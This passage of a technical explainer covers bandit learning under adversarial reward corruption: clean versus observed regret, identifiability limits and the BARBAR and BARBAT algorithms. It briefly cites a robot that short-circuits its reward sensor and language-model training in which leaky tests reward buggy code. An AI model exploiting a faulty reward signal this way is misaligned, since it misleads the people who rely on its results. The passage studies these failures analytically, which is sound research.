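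*LEARN* (2024) uses "clean regret" for regret on the untouched rounds only, while van Erven, Sachs and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Online Convex Optimization in the Presence of Outliers*, call the same idea "robust regret". In both papers, the learner picks a point from a continuous set instead of one of K arms. Van Erven and colleagues show that a simple filter on extreme gradients adds regret of order k when there are k outliers. No learner can do better if an adversary chooses the outliers, so k has to grow more slowly than the number of rounds. They can allow a fixed share of outliers only by assuming that the observations are independent and identically distributed and that the outliers are those in an extreme quantile of the distribution.

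### The same ratings, two different costs

Suppose corruption lowers A's mean observed reward from 0.70 to 0.55, while B's stays at 0.60. B is now the apparent best arm, though A is still the true best arm. Over 10,000 rounds, the expected regrets are:

| Learner | Clean regret | Observed regret |
|---|---|---|
| Always pulls A | 0 | 500 |
| Always pulls B | 1,000 | 0 |
| Pulls each half the time | 500 | 250 |

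Each pull of B adds 0.10 to clean regret only, and each pull of A adds 0.05 to observed regret only. Pulls of D add to both, and every pull adds to at least one. The best compromise is to pull A in two thirds of the rounds and B in the rest, which makes each regret about 333. These totals grow in proportion to T, so no algorithm can keep both regrets growing more slowly than T.

A guarantee on observed regret can therefore ensure a large clean regret. Exp3 can pull A at most about 5,140 times here without exceeding its bound of 257, so its clean regret is at least 486. Over a million rounds, the bound is about 2,570, so Exp3 pulls A at most about 51,000 times. Its clean regret is then at least 94,900, close to the 100,000 it would lose by always pulling B. Exp3 still succeeds by the standard of observed regret, since it has learned to play the arm with the best observed rewards.

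The three measures can give different values for the same run. With the 500 swaps described earlier, which make A and B tie, a learner that always pulls B has a clean regret of 1,000. On the 9,500 untouched rounds, A leads B by only 500, because the other 500 of its lead came from the swapped rounds, so uncorrupted-rounds regret is 500. In each swapped round, B appears to earn 1 and A to earn 0. The learner therefore appears to gain 500 over A in those rounds, which cancels the loss on the untouched rounds and makes observed regret 0.

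Gupta and colleagues use the same kind of cancellation to explain how Exp3 can keep its √T regret guarantee at any level of corruption. When swaps make two arms indistinguishable, the algorithm can incur a loss proportional to T on uncorrupted rounds and offset it with apparent gains on corrupted ones. Uncorrupted-rounds regret excludes those gains, so no algorithm can guarantee √T regret on that measure at every level of corruption.

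### Whether corruption changes the outcome or only the record

The choice between clean and observed regret depends on which losses the learner incurs. Ito (2021), in *On Optimal Robustness to Adversarial Corruption in Online Decision Problems*, discusses this choice for prediction with expert advice, a problem similar to the bandit problem except that the learner sees every option's loss after each round. If corruption changes an expert's prediction itself, anyone who follows that expert incurs the corrupted loss, so Ito recommends observed regret. If corruption changes only what the learner sees, the learner still incurs the clean loss, so Ito recommends clean regret.

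Suppose A's ratings average 0.55 because its chef left on the first day. The meals are now worse, and a site that keeps sending visitors to A has 500 fewer satisfied visitors than if it sent them to B. If the ratings instead average 0.55 because rivals post fake reviews, the meals are unchanged, and a site that switches to B has 1,000 fewer satisfied visitors than if it stayed with A. The ratings can be identical in both cases, but the right choice is B in the first and A in the second.

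Clean regret suits problems with faulty sensors. If a monitor misrecords a patient's response to a drug, the error does not change the patient's health. *CRIMED* (Agrawal, Mathieu and colleagues, 2023) studies this kind of problem. The learner always receives a genuine reward, but its observations are contaminated at rate ε. The paper defines regret on the uncorrupted rewards and lists measurement and recording errors among its motivations. Observed regret would be useless in this model because a single false reading of one billion would outweigh every real outcome in the run.

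Click fraud also affects the record and not the quality of the advertisement. When a bot views a page without clicking, the learner gets no information about how customers respond. Gupta and colleagues argue that regret on corrupted rewards is the wrong measure for click fraud and fake reviews, and that the learner should be judged on the uncorrupted rounds. This suits bot page views particularly well because there was no customer to win or lose. If a false report instead replaces a real diner's rating, the diner's actual experience still matters, and clean regret includes it.

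Fake clicks are harder to classify if the platform charges advertisers per click. The platform keeps the money from a fake click until someone detects the fraud and demands a refund, so observed rewards track its income. The advertiser, however, has paid for a click that didn't come from a real customer. Ito's test therefore has a different result for each party, and the algorithm's designer has to decide whose outcome to optimize for.

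The building works next to a restaurant are disputable for another reason. They clearly change the diners' outcome, but whether that outcome matters depends on how someone will use the ratings. Lykouris and colleagues assume that the learner receives the altered reward as well as observing it, so disappointing evenings count as real losses. That is reasonable for a site deciding where to send people tonight. But an editor might use the same ratings to choose restaurants for next year's guide, when the works will be over. Clean regret is the better measure for the editor, who wants to know how good the restaurant is without the noise.

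When a real change is temporary, neither benchmark describes the best possible play. Suppose the works lower A's mean to 0.40 for the first 5,000 rounds, and it then returns to 0.70. Always pulling A satisfies 5,500 visitors in all and always pulling B satisfies 6,000, so B is the benchmark for observed regret. A learner that pulls B during the works and A afterwards satisfies 6,500. Its observed regret is −500, because the formula compares it only with learners that never switch.

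### Why the two regrets differ by at most 2C

A corruption budget limits how far apart clean and observed regret can be. Choose any arm a as the comparison. Replacing clean rewards with observed ones changes the learner's regret against that arm by

Σₜ [x(a, t) − r(a, t)] − Σₜ [x(aₜ, t) − r(aₜ, t)]

The first sum is the total change to the rewards of arm a, and the second is the total change to the rewards of the arms the learner pulled. The budget C counts the largest change to any arm in each round, so both sums lie between −C and C. Their difference therefore lies between −2C and 2C. This is true for every comparison arm, so it is also true after taking the maximum, even if the two maxima belong to different arms:

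|clean regret − observed regret| ≤ 2C

Ito states this bound. It cannot be smaller in general, because with the 500 swaps, the learner that always pulls B has a clean regret of 1,000 and an observed regret of 0, a difference of exactly twice the budget of 500.

Wang and colleagues give the same limit for attacks that come after the pull. In their model, a limit of C would be enough if the attack left the rewards of unpulled arms unchanged. The first sum would then change only in rounds when the learner pulls the comparison arm, and in those rounds the changes to the two sums cancel. They state their results only for clean regret because, they say, most of their bounds already grow at least linearly with C, so the looser limit makes little difference.

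A similar conversion appears in *Finite and Corruption-Robust Regret Bounds in Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (2026), where a learner infers what an agent values by watching its choices. C is the number of rounds in which the agent fails to choose the best available action. One can measure the learner's regret against the agent's actual choices or against the best available ones, and the second regret exceeds the first by at most about C. The paper treats the two as equivalent up to constant factors, which is safe only for bounds that grow at least linearly with C.

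### When C grows with T

The conversion is useful only if 2C is small compared with the largest clean regret the learner could incur. With a budget of 100 and an observed regret of 50, clean regret is at most 250, so the learner has pulled B at most 2,500 times in 10,000 rounds. With a budget of 500, even an observed regret of zero allows a clean regret of 1,000, the same as pulling B in every round. In general, an observed regret of zero stops ruling this out at C = TΔ/2, the budget at which corruption can make two arms tie.

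Lowering A's mean to 0.55 takes a budget of at least 1,500. The conversion then allows a difference of 3,000, which is as much as the site would lose by sending every visitor to D, so the bound is true but rules nothing out.

If corruption affects a fixed share of rounds, a longer run does not reduce the conversion term per round. Suppose that in 1% of rounds an adversary changes one reward by 1, so its budget is C = 0.01T. The conversion term is then 0.02T, which is 200 after 10,000 rounds and 20,000 after a million. Even an algorithm whose observed regret grows only as √T could still lose 0.02 per round on average, the same as pulling B a fifth of the time, however long the run. This conversion can guarantee that the average loss falls to zero only if C grows more slowly than T.

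### From a square root to a straight line

Some of the strongest results for corrupted bandits have regret that grows only with the square root of C. For Tsallis-INF, the relative of Exp3 whose workings come later, Zimmert and Seldin prove a bound of order

S + √(S × C), where S = Σ (log T)/Δᵢ over the suboptimal arms

This is a bound on observed regret. Adding the conversion term gives a bound on clean regret of order

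S + √(S × C) + 2C

With the three restaurants and 10,000 rounds, S is about 123. If we ignore the constants in the original bound, a budget of 100 gives a square-root term of 111 and a conversion term of 200. Raising the budget to 400 doubles the square-root term to 222 but quadruples the conversion term to 800. The conversion term is larger for any budget above about 31.

The square root of the product of two numbers is never more than their average, so √(S × C) is at most (S + C)/2, and the whole formula is at most 1.5S + 2.5C. A square-root bound on observed regret therefore gives a linear bound on clean regret.

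The linear term is unavoidable because an adversary that swaps rewards can force a clean regret of order C on any learner, as the next section shows. *Prediction with Corrupted Expert Advice* (Amir, Attias and colleagues, 2020) studies the case in which the true losses are random and only the feedback is corrupted. According to Ito, its bound for N experts is of order (log N)/Δ + C and is tight for clean regret.

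The square-root result is still the more informative of the two. Ito's bound on observed regret for the expert problem is of order (log N)/Δ + √(C (log N)/Δ). Adding 2C recovers the linear bound of Amir and colleagues on clean regret, but converting their bound to observed regret gives only a linear bound. Ito regards the square-root bound as the first theoretical evidence that these algorithms withstand corruption better than Follow the Leader, which always chooses the expert with the best record so far.

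### Two papers to read with care

Zimmert and Seldin write that their corruption bound improves on those of Lykouris and colleagues and of Gupta and colleagues. In their paper, *Tsallis-INF*, the learner suffers the corrupted loss it observes. Lykouris and colleagues also define regret with corrupted rewards, but Gupta and colleagues bound clean regret, with a corruption term of order KC, so only the first comparison is between bounds on the same kind of regret.

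The newer algorithm's advantage in robustness is smaller than a comparison of √C with KC suggests. With three arms and a budget of 400, again leaving out constants, the √C term is 222 and the KC term is 1,200. On clean regret, however, the 222 becomes 222 + 800 = 1,022. Zimmert and Seldin's result is still an improvement, but mostly because it removes the factor K from the term that is linear in C, and little of the gain comes from the square root.

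Zimmert and Seldin's bound applies to regret measured against the apparent best arm, but each Δᵢ in it is a clean gap, measured from the true best arm before corruption. They note that corruption may change which arm is best, in which case the regret and the gaps refer to different arms. Because the gaps are clean, the bound is easy to misread as one on regret against the true best arm.

In the second paper, *Efficient and Optimal Policy Gradient Algorithm for Corrupted Multi-armed Bandits*, Liu, Wang and Fang (2025) warn that the square-root bounds use another definition of regret, and that the two definitions differ by order C. They therefore restate the guarantee for Tsallis-INF as order C + K(log T)/Δ when they compare algorithms. But they list Lykouris and colleagues among the papers that compare arms by their true rewards, although the formula in that paper uses corrupted rewards. This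 error does not affect the order of the upper bounds they quote from that paper, which already grow at least linearly with C, but it would matter to a reader who used the list to decide whether a square-root bound needed converting.

Comparing regret bounds requires checking the type of regret as well as which rewards each paper uses. Lykouris and colleagues also prove that an algorithm with logarithmic pseudo-regret on clean rewards can, with constant probability, suffer regret of the same order as C on some corrupted problems. This lower bound is compatible with the square-root bound for Tsallis-INF, although both concern observed rewards, because it describes what can happen in a single run, while Zimmert and Seldin bound pseudo-regret. In pseudo-regret, runs in which the learner does much better than the benchmark can offset runs in which it does much worse.

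Observed regret is still used. Zhao and Tan define regret with the loss vectors after corruption, so their square-root bounds from November 2026 also need an extra term of order C before they apply to clean regret. Their lower bound includes a ceiling of order √T on the regret that corruption can force, and this ceiling needs the same extra term. An algorithm with a worst-case guarantee can keep observed regret below such a ceiling whatever the adversary does, but clean regret can grow in proportion to T.

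## Why observations alone cannot always reveal the true best arm

An algorithm that trusts observed rewards can have a large clean regret. In some cases, no algorithm can detect the corruption and allow for it, because two situations with different best arms produce exactly the same feedback.

### Two worlds, one set of reports

Suppose a site's reports on restaurant A average 0.525 and its reports on B average 0.60, no matter how many visitors it sends. These averages could come from an honest world, in which every report is genuine and B is better, or from the fraud world of the earlier example, in which A satisfies 70% of its visitors but a quarter of its reports are fake zeros.

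| | Clean mean of A | Clean mean of B | Observed mean of A | Observed mean of B | True best arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest world | 0.525 | 0.60 | 0.525 | 0.60 | B |
| Fraud world | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.525 | 0.60 | A |

The argument that no learner can do well in both worlds has three premises:

1. The two worlds have different true best arms.
2. Each arm's observed rewards have the same distribution in both worlds.
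3. The learner chooses arms using only its past observations and its own random draws.

In round 1 the learner has no data, so it picks each arm with the same probability in both worlds. The reward it then sees has the same distribution in both, so its choices also have the same distribution in round 2 and every later round. The expected number of times it pulls A in 10,000 rounds is therefore the same number, n, in both worlds. If it never pulls D, its clean regret is 0.10 × (10,000 − n) in the fraud world and 0.075 × n in the honest world. Always pulling A gives a regret of 750 in the honest world, and always pulling B gives 1,000 in the fraud world. The larger of the two regrets is smallest at n ≈ 5,714, where both are about 429. No learner can guarantee a lower regret across both worlds, and this minimum grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

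The honest world has no corruption, so any algorithm that performs well on clean rewards must pull B there in nearly every round. It must then also pull B in nearly every round of the fraud world, where it loses almost 0.10 per round. So no algorithm can perform well both on clean rewards and under this fraud.

The second premise holds here because restaurant reports are all 0 or 1, so the mean determines the distribution. With ratings from one to five stars, the corruption would have to match the share of each rating as well as the average. A surplus of one-star ratings might look suspicious, but the learner can prove fraud only if it knows what honest ratings look like.

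A standard formula, which *On the Hardness of Bandit Learning* (2025) uses, makes the argument precise. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are, which is zero when they are the same:

KL between the two worlds' histories = sum over arms of expected pulls × KL between that arm's two observed distributions

If every arm's observed distributions match, every term is zero, no matter how many pulls the learner makes or how it chooses them. The true best arm is then not identifiable, meaning that the distribution of the observations and the assumptions made do not together determine which arm it is.

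### Swapping a 0 and a 1

In the pair above, only one world contains corruption, but Gupta and colleagues give an example in which both contain the same amount. One arm always gives a reward of 1 and the other always gives 0. In each round, the adversary tosses a fair coin to decide whether to swap the two rewards. Each arm then shows 0 or 1 with equal probability, whichever arm is better.

Each swap uses one unit of the corruption budget, so the expected corruption over T rounds is T/2. The learner has no way to favour the better arm. If it pulls the left arm in 70% of rounds, it does so whether that arm's true reward is 1 or 0. In at least one of these two cases, it picks the wrong arm at least half the time, so its clean regret is at least the expected corruption, T/2.

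For a smaller budget C, the adversary makes the random swaps only in the first 2C rounds. With C = 100, the first 200 rounds are coin tosses and the rest are clean. The learner can find the better arm soon after round 200, but by then its expected loss is at least 100 in one of the two cases. The number of swaps varies from run to run, typically by about 7 either way. Gupta and colleagues conclude that corruption can force a clean regret of order C on any algorithm, for every C up to T/2.

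The same loss is possible when the arms are closer together. As shown earlier, 500 well-chosen swaps make A and B look equal for 10,000 rounds, so 100 swaps can do so for 2,000. If B were the better restaurant by the same margin, the opposite swaps would produce the same reports, with both restaurants averaging 0.65. In one of the two cases, the learner therefore pulls the wrong restaurant at least half the time and again loses at least 2,000 × 0.10 / 2 = 100. The same number of swaps can hide a smaller gap for more rounds, but each wrong pull loses proportionately less.

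### Why Exp3 does not escape the lower bound

Exp3's guarantee holds at every level of corruption, which seems to contradict this result. With two arms and 10,000 rounds, Exp3's pseudo-regret stays below about 167. But if the adversary makes random swaps throughout, every learner has a regret of at least 5,000 in one of the two cases.

There is no contradiction, because Exp3's guarantee covers only observed regret. Suppose it pulls each arm in half of the swapped rounds and half of the untouched ones. Against the better arm, its rewards are:

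| | Exp3 | Better arm | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed rewards, 5,000 untouched rounds | 2,500 | 5,000 | 2,500 behind |
| Observed rewards, 5,000 swapped rounds | 2,500 | 0 | 2,500 ahead |
| Clean rewards, all 10,000 rounds | 5,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 behind |

The observed regret is therefore zero and the clean regret is 5,000. The zero is not a result of Exp3's choices, because every arm looks like a fair coin and even a learner that always pulls the worse arm has an expected observed regret of zero.

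When the corruption budget C is small, Exp3's guarantee also limits clean regret, because clean and observed regret differ by at most 2C. With C = 100, Exp3's clean regret is at most about 367, while no learner can guarantee less than about 100. Corruption can also force some observed regret, but much less. Ito constructs corruption that shrinks the gaps between arms to prove a lower bound on observed regret in bandits of order K/Δ + √(CK/Δ), which grows only with the square root of C.

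### A reward function and its mirror image

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) applies the same reasoning to a broader problem. The agent moves between states, each with a true reward between 0 and 1, and a corruption function turns that reward into the one the agent observes. A bandit is the special case in which each arm is a state the agent can reach in one step. In one of the paper's examples, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading.

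Their no-free-lunch theorem assumes that every reward function and every corruption function is possible. Under that assumption, the worst-case regret of any policy is at least half that of the worst policy.

The proof pairs each world with a mirror image. Suppose a state's true reward is r and the corruption function is g, so the agent observes g(r). In the mirror image, the true reward is 1 − r, and the corruption subtracts it from 1 before applying g, so the agent again observes g(r).

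The agent therefore behaves the same way in both worlds, and a step that earns r in one earns 1 − r in the other. If its true rewards over t steps add up to G in the original world, they add up to t − G in the mirror image. Let M and m be the highest and lowest totals that any policy could earn in the original. The highest possible total in the mirror image is then t − m, and the agent's two regrets are

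original: M − G

mirror image: (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m

These two quantities add up to M − m, so at least one of them is (M − m)/2 or more. M − m is also the regret of the worst policy in the original world. Applying the argument to the world where M − m is largest proves the theorem.

For the three restaurants, the mirror image has means of 0.30 for A, 0.40 for B and 0.60 for D, and the site records every satisfied visitor as disappointed and vice versa. Always pulling A gives a regret of 0 in the original and 3,000 in the mirror image. Always pulling B gives 1,000 and 2,000, and always pulling D gives 3,000 and 0. The two regrets add up to 3,000 for every learner, so no learner can keep both below 1,500.

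Everitt and colleagues call the theorem "not surprising", because if every corruption function is possible, observed rewards need not have any connection to the true ones. The robot cannot tell whether the false reward is the one for standing in the shower or the one for baking cakes. A site that is confident most of its reports are honest can dismiss the mirror-image explanation, in which every report is reversed.

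Dismissing the mirror image still does not make the best arm identifiable, because the fraud world needs only a quarter of the reports on one restaurant to be fake. If the assumptions allow even one pair of worlds with matching observations and different best arms, the learner cannot succeed in both. The no-free-lunch theorem covers the extreme case in which every such pair is possible. Everitt and colleagues therefore study narrower assumptions and richer feedback, such as observing one state's reward from another state.

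### More data and random choices

More reports of the same kind cannot distinguish the honest world from the fraud world, because the observed means are 0.525 and 0.60 in both. Extra reports only make the estimates of those means more precise.

Pooling reports does not help either. *Communication-Corruption Coupling and Verification in Cooperative Multi-Objective Bandits* (Shi, 2026) studies a team of N learners that share what they observe. If the corruption budget can grow in proportion to the team's total number of pulls, regret must too, unless the team obtains some clean observations. Sharing can even make the regret caused by corruption N times as large if every learner adds everyone else's raw reports to its own data, because a single false report then misleads all N learners.

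More rounds help if the total corruption stays fixed. With a budget of 100, the adversary can hide the order of A and B for 2,000 rounds but not for 20,000. Whether the learner can find the better arm therefore depends on the amount of corruption per round. Zhong, Cheung and Tan (2020), in *Probabilistic Sequential Shrinking*, consider a learner that has T pulls to find the best of L arms. They show that if corruption per round is high enough, no algorithm's chance of success approaches 1 as T grows.

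Choosing arms at random does not help the learner tell the two worlds apart either. The two-worlds argument also covers randomized learners, because their random draws contain no information about which world they are in. Randomness can still make a limited corruption budget less effective by hiding which arm the learner will pull next. The algorithm of Zhong and colleagues draws at random from the arms still under consideration, and it can tolerate about L times as much corruption per round as a similar algorithm with a fixed schedule.

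### Knowing how much corruption there is

The lower bound of order C holds even when the learner knows C. In the swapping example, both worlds have the same budget, so the learner cannot use it to tell which arm is better. A learner that knows C = 100 could ignore the first 200 rewards, but it still has to pull an arm in each of those rounds. Wang and colleagues prove that if the adversary can see each pull before acting, the lower bound rises to order KC, even when the learner knows the budget.

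A learner that knows C can still identify the best arm when C is small. If the observed means are 0.525 for A and 0.60 for B, B leads by 750 over 10,000 rounds. Corruption can create a lead of at most 2C, so if C is below 375, then, leaving chance aside, B really is better. The fraud world needs a corruption of about 1,750, which is far more than this budget allows. With a larger budget, the learner cannot be sure. Knowing the contamination rate helps in a similar way, but the learner can use only the part of a gap that contamination cannot hide, which is called the effective gap.

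Gupta and colleagues also show that knowing C can reduce regret. The learner can then use a version of arm elimination that gathers enough data in each stage to dilute C units of corruption, which reduces the corruption term in their bound from order KC to order C.

### Prior beliefs about the corruption

A learner may have reason to suspect fraud before it sees any reports. Suppose the site's prior probability is 90% for the fraud world and 10% for the honest world. Each possible sequence of reports has the same probability in both worlds, so Bayes' rule leaves the probability of the fraud world at 90% even after a million reports.

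The site can still use its 90% belief in fraud to choose an arm. Pulling A has an expected regret of 0.10 × 0.075 = 0.0075 per round, compared with 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.09 for B. A is the better choice whenever the site believes the probability of fraud is above about 43%. But if there is no fraud, the site loses 0.075 per round by pulling A and can never learn this from the reports.

Gustafson (2020), in *Parameter Restrictions for the Sake of Identification*, analyses this kind of inference using an HIV survey of 787 people, of whom 699 tested negative, 52 tested positive and 36 had missing results. The infected share of those surveyed must lie between 6.6% and 11.2%, depending on how many of the 36 were infected. Surveying more people would not reveal the infection rate among those whose results are missing. If the analyst starts by considering every such rate equally likely, they remain equally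 likely whatever the other results are.

Data can still change a belief about whether an assumption holds. Gustafson gives a 50% prior probability to the assumption that missing results have nothing to do with infection. The survey data raise this to 79%, even though the assumption is well known to be untestable. Strangely, the change depends only on how many results are missing, because the two prior models make different predictions about that number. Similarly, a site that believes honest restaurants rarely average below 0.55 will treat A's average of 0.525 as evidence of fraud. That may be sensible, but the reports cannot confirm the site's belief about honest restaurants.

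A prior can also fail badly when very few arms are corrupt. Suppose ten arms show rewards of 0.1, 0.2, and so on up to 1.0, and at most two of them are corrupt. A Bayesian learner seeking the highest true reward will eventually settle on some arm, for example the one showing 1.0. But the observations would be the same if corruption had swapped the rewards of the arms showing 1.0 and 0.1. The learner would then earn 0.1 per round when it could earn 1.0. Everitt and colleagues prove a general version of this for almost any prior, with a worst-case regret of 1 − 1/n per round for n possibly corrupt states. A learner whose prior correctly makes the worst case unlikely may still do well on average.

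Preferring simple explanations does not reliably help. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, study the related problem of inferring what people want from what they do. A person who pursues a goal sensibly behaves exactly like someone who wants the opposite and consistently acts against that desire. The second description differs from the first by only two minus signs, so it is barely more complex. Their result depends on a "reasonable" choice of language for measuring simplicity, and they present it as semi-formal. In the restaurant case, a rule that reverses all reports is also short to describe, so simplicity alone is only weak evidence against it.

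### Slow learning and impossible learning

Corruption slows learning but does not prevent it if the observations still differ even slightly between two possible worlds. Suppose the clean means are 0.70 for arm A and 0.60 for arm B in one world, and the reverse in the other. Without corruption, each pull adds about 0.022 to the KL divergence between the two worlds' observation histories, which reaches 1 after about 45 pulls. If corruption shrinks the observed gap to 0.01, reaching 1 takes about 4,550 pulls. At a divergence of 1, any learner still has at least a 9% chance of naming the wrong arm in one of the two worlds. If corruption closes the observed gap completely, the divergence stays at zero and no number of pulls is enough to identify the best arm.

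The theory of partial monitoring, which covers games where feedback need not reveal the reward, makes a similar distinction. According to *Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision-Making* (2023), the lowest worst-case regret over T rounds in a finite linear game is zero or grows as √T, T^(2/3) or T. Games where it grows as T are called hopeless, and *On the Minimax Regret in Online Ranking with Top-k Feedback* (2023) gives the example of two actions with the same feedback. Finite linear games have no growth rate between T^(2/3) and T, but corruption can produce one. If the corruption budget C grows as T^0.9, for instance, the swapping adversary can force a clean regret of that order.

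Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, study the distinction in language-model training, where an automatic checker rewards answers that pass its tests. They model types of answer as arms and measure the checker's quality by

J = (chance that a correct answer passes) − (chance that a wrong answer passes)

If a checker treats all correct answers alike and all wrong answers alike, the difference in expected reward between two arms is their difference in correctness multiplied by J, the rate at which the checker accepts correct answers minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. In a theoretical model of training, a positive J slows learning without changing the outcome, a J of zero gives training no direction, and a negative J makes wrong answers take over. In an experiment on Python tasks with artificial noise, a small model's accuracy on held-out problems rose when J was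 positive and fell when it was negative.

A negative J harms a learner that treats observed rewards as true rewards, but a learner that knows J is negative can still find the best arm by choosing the one with the lowest observed mean. If the learner does not know the sign of J, the observations may not be enough to identify the best arm. In the earlier example of randomised response, J is 0.5 and the observed means are 0.60, 0.55 and 0.45. The observed means would be the same if the true means were 0.30, 0.40 and 0.60 and visitors reversed their answers 75% of the time, which would make J −0.5.

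A positive J does not guarantee the right order if the error rates differ between arms. In the fraud world, J is 0.75 for A and 1 for B, yet B wrongly appears better. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) suggests why this matters in practice. In training with imperfect test suites, it found no growth in wrong answers across three model families, as a positive J predicts. But close to half of the reward given by mistake went to programs with real bugs, concentrated on particular tasks. If a task's tests never catch a certain bug, a program with that bug gets the same reward as a correct one, so further training on those tests cannot favor the correct one.

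## Assuming a limited total amount of corruption

A learner can still do well if the corruption budget C is small compared with ΔT, the reward it would lose by pulling the second-best arm in every round. For restaurants A and B over 10,000 rounds, ΔT is 1,000. A rival with a budget of 100 can corrupt the first hundred or so reports on A, but not thousands. The algorithms built on this assumption also require the corrupter to commit to its changes before the learner draws an arm, so it spends part of its budget on rewards the learner never sees.

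### Layers of elimination

Arm elimination discards A in the early attack because its confidence intervals allow for chance but not for corruption. Given a limit on C, the learner can widen the intervals. Lykouris and colleagues add C/n to the confidence radius after n pulls. With C at 144, A's radius after its 205 false zeros is about 1.00 instead of 0.30, so A survives. From then on, A's average is about 0.70 − 144/n, and the 144/n added to the radius exactly offsets the shortfall.

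When all the reports are honest, the wider intervals make the learner slower to drop D. It needs about 2,350 pulls of each restaurant instead of 820, and its regret over 10,000 rounds rises from about 700 to about 1,090.

For a learner that does not know C, Lykouris and colleagues run about log₂ T copies of arm elimination, called layers, side by side. Each layer keeps its own averages. In each round the learner draws layer ℓ with probability 2^(−ℓ), giving any leftover probability to layer 1, and the chosen layer picks the arm and records the reward. Layer 8 runs in about one round out of 256, so on average it receives only 1/256 of the corruption, which is about 0.56 when the budget is 144.

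Low-numbered layers learn fast but may discard A, while high-numbered layers learn slowly but are more robust to corruption. When a layer drops an arm, every faster layer must drop it too, but slower layers are unaffected. If the chosen layer has no arms left, the learner pulls an arm from the fastest layer that still has some.

In 10,000 rounds, layer 8 runs only about 39 times, which gives it 13 pulls of each restaurant. It needs at least 820 pulls of each to drop D, which takes more than 600,000 rounds. Until then, the faster layers may pull a bad arm repeatedly. The regret bound therefore multiplies C by both K and 1/Δ, and most later work has tried to remove those two factors.

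### How BARBAR gives bad arms another chance

Gupta and colleagues replaced the layers with a single sequence of epochs. Their algorithm is called BARBAR, for "Bandit Algorithm with Robustness: Bad Arms get Recourse". It starts with an estimated gap of 1 for every arm, and in epoch m it does the following:

1. It plans nᵢ = λ/(estimated gap of arm i)² pulls for each arm, where λ is a constant and the estimate comes from the previous epoch.
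2. It adds up the planned pulls to get the epoch's length, N. In each of the N rounds, it draws arm i at random with probability nᵢ/N.
3. At the end, it divides each arm's total observed reward in this epoch by nᵢ to get an average, rᵢ.
4. It subtracts one sixteenth of each arm's old estimated gap from that arm's average, as a margin for error. The highest result becomes the benchmark, r*.
5. It sets each arm's new estimated gap to r* − rᵢ, or to 2^(−m) if that is larger, and discards the epoch's rewards.

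An arm that looks good has a small estimated gap, so BARBAR pulls it many times. At least one arm always ends up at the floor of 2^(−m), so the planned number of pulls for the most-pulled arm quadruples each epoch. BARBAR never discards an arm. An estimated gap is at most about 1, so even the worst-looking arm gets roughly λ pulls or more in every epoch.

Because the draws are random, the corrupter cannot save its budget for rounds when the learner will pull a particular arm. Corruption of C_m during an epoch of N rounds therefore shifts any arm's average by about C_m/N, however rarely the learner pulls that arm.

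### An epoch in which B looks better than A

The published value of λ, 1,024 × ln(8K log₂ T/δ), where δ is the accepted chance of failure, is too large for a run of 10,000 rounds. With three arms, λ is above 5,900 for any δ, so the first epoch would last more than 17,700 rounds and the learner would choose equally among the restaurants for the whole run. Setting λ to 10 illustrates the mechanism, though the theorem does not cover that value.

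Suppose a corrupter turns two in every seven of arm A's ones into zeros during epoch 4, lowering its mean from 0.70 to 0.50. Ignoring random variation, this uses a budget of about 281 over 1,404 rounds.

| Epoch | Rounds | Pulls of A | Pulls of B | Pulls of D | Observed mean of A | New estimated gap of A | New estimated gap of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 458 | 160 | 160 | 138 | 0.70 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
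| 4 (corrupted) | 1,404 | 640 | 640 | 124 | 0.50 | 0.092 | 0.063 |
| 5 | 4,008 | 1,177 | 2,560 | 271 | 0.70 | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| 6 | 11,482 | 10,240 | 1,126 | 116 | 0.70 | 0.016 | 0.098 |

After epoch 4, B sets the benchmark at about 0.592, so A seems to be 0.092 behind. B therefore gets more than twice as many pulls as A in epoch 5. But A still gets 1,177 pulls, all with honest rewards, and its average returns to 0.70 because the 640 corrupted observations no longer count. A then sets the next benchmark and gets 89% of the pulls in epoch 6. A run of 10,000 rounds ends partway through that epoch.

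The attack raises the regret of epoch 5 from about 153 to 337, an increase of 184, which is less than the corrupter's budget of 281. Keeping A at 0.50 for epoch 5 would require another 800 units of corruption, and each further epoch would require more because the epochs keep growing. A corrupted epoch also has a small lasting effect because the old estimated gaps enter the margin for error. In the proof, this effect shrinks by a factor of eight per epoch while the limit on epoch length grows by a factor of four, so the total damage from one corrupted epoch is finite.

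BARBAR's corruption term is of order KC, and Gupta and colleagues give an example in which its regret is that large. One arm always gives a reward of 1, and the other K − 1 always give 0. By a late epoch, BARBAR pulls the good arm almost every time. A corrupter then sets that arm's reward to 0 for one whole epoch, so all K arms look the same. In the next epoch, BARBAR pulls each arm about as often as it had been pulling the good one. Each of the K − 1 bad arms gets a number of pulls of order C, so the total regret is of order KC.

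A learner with extra knowledge can avoid the factor K. If it knows that all the corruption comes at the start, but not how long it lasts, it can run ordinary arm elimination and restart it at rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. For example, corruption that ends by round 615 doesn't affect what the learner does after the restart at round 1,024. A learner that knows the smallest gap can give every arm except the last epoch's winner the same fixed number of pulls in each epoch. Gupta and colleagues left open whether a learner without such knowledge could also avoid the factor.

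### BARBAT and SAMBA

It can, if the corrupter cannot influence how long an epoch lasts. Hu and Chen (2025), in *A Near-optimal, Scalable and Corruption-tolerant Framework for Stochastic Bandits*, fix the length of epoch m in advance at about Kλ × 4^(m−1) rounds, where their λ rises slowly from epoch to epoch. Their algorithm, BARBAT ("Bad Arms get Recourse, Best Arm gets Trust"), plans pulls for most arms as BARBAR does and gives all the remaining rounds to the arm with the highest average in the previous epoch.

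In the example with one good arm, BARBAT's epochs are already long enough to pull all K arms equally. Hiding the good arm for a whole epoch therefore takes about K times as much corruption as it does against BARBAR. The next epoch is at most 14/3 times as long, so the regret in that epoch is of order C. The leading arm can be the wrong one to rely on, but putting an arm with a large gap in the lead takes a correspondingly large amount of corruption.

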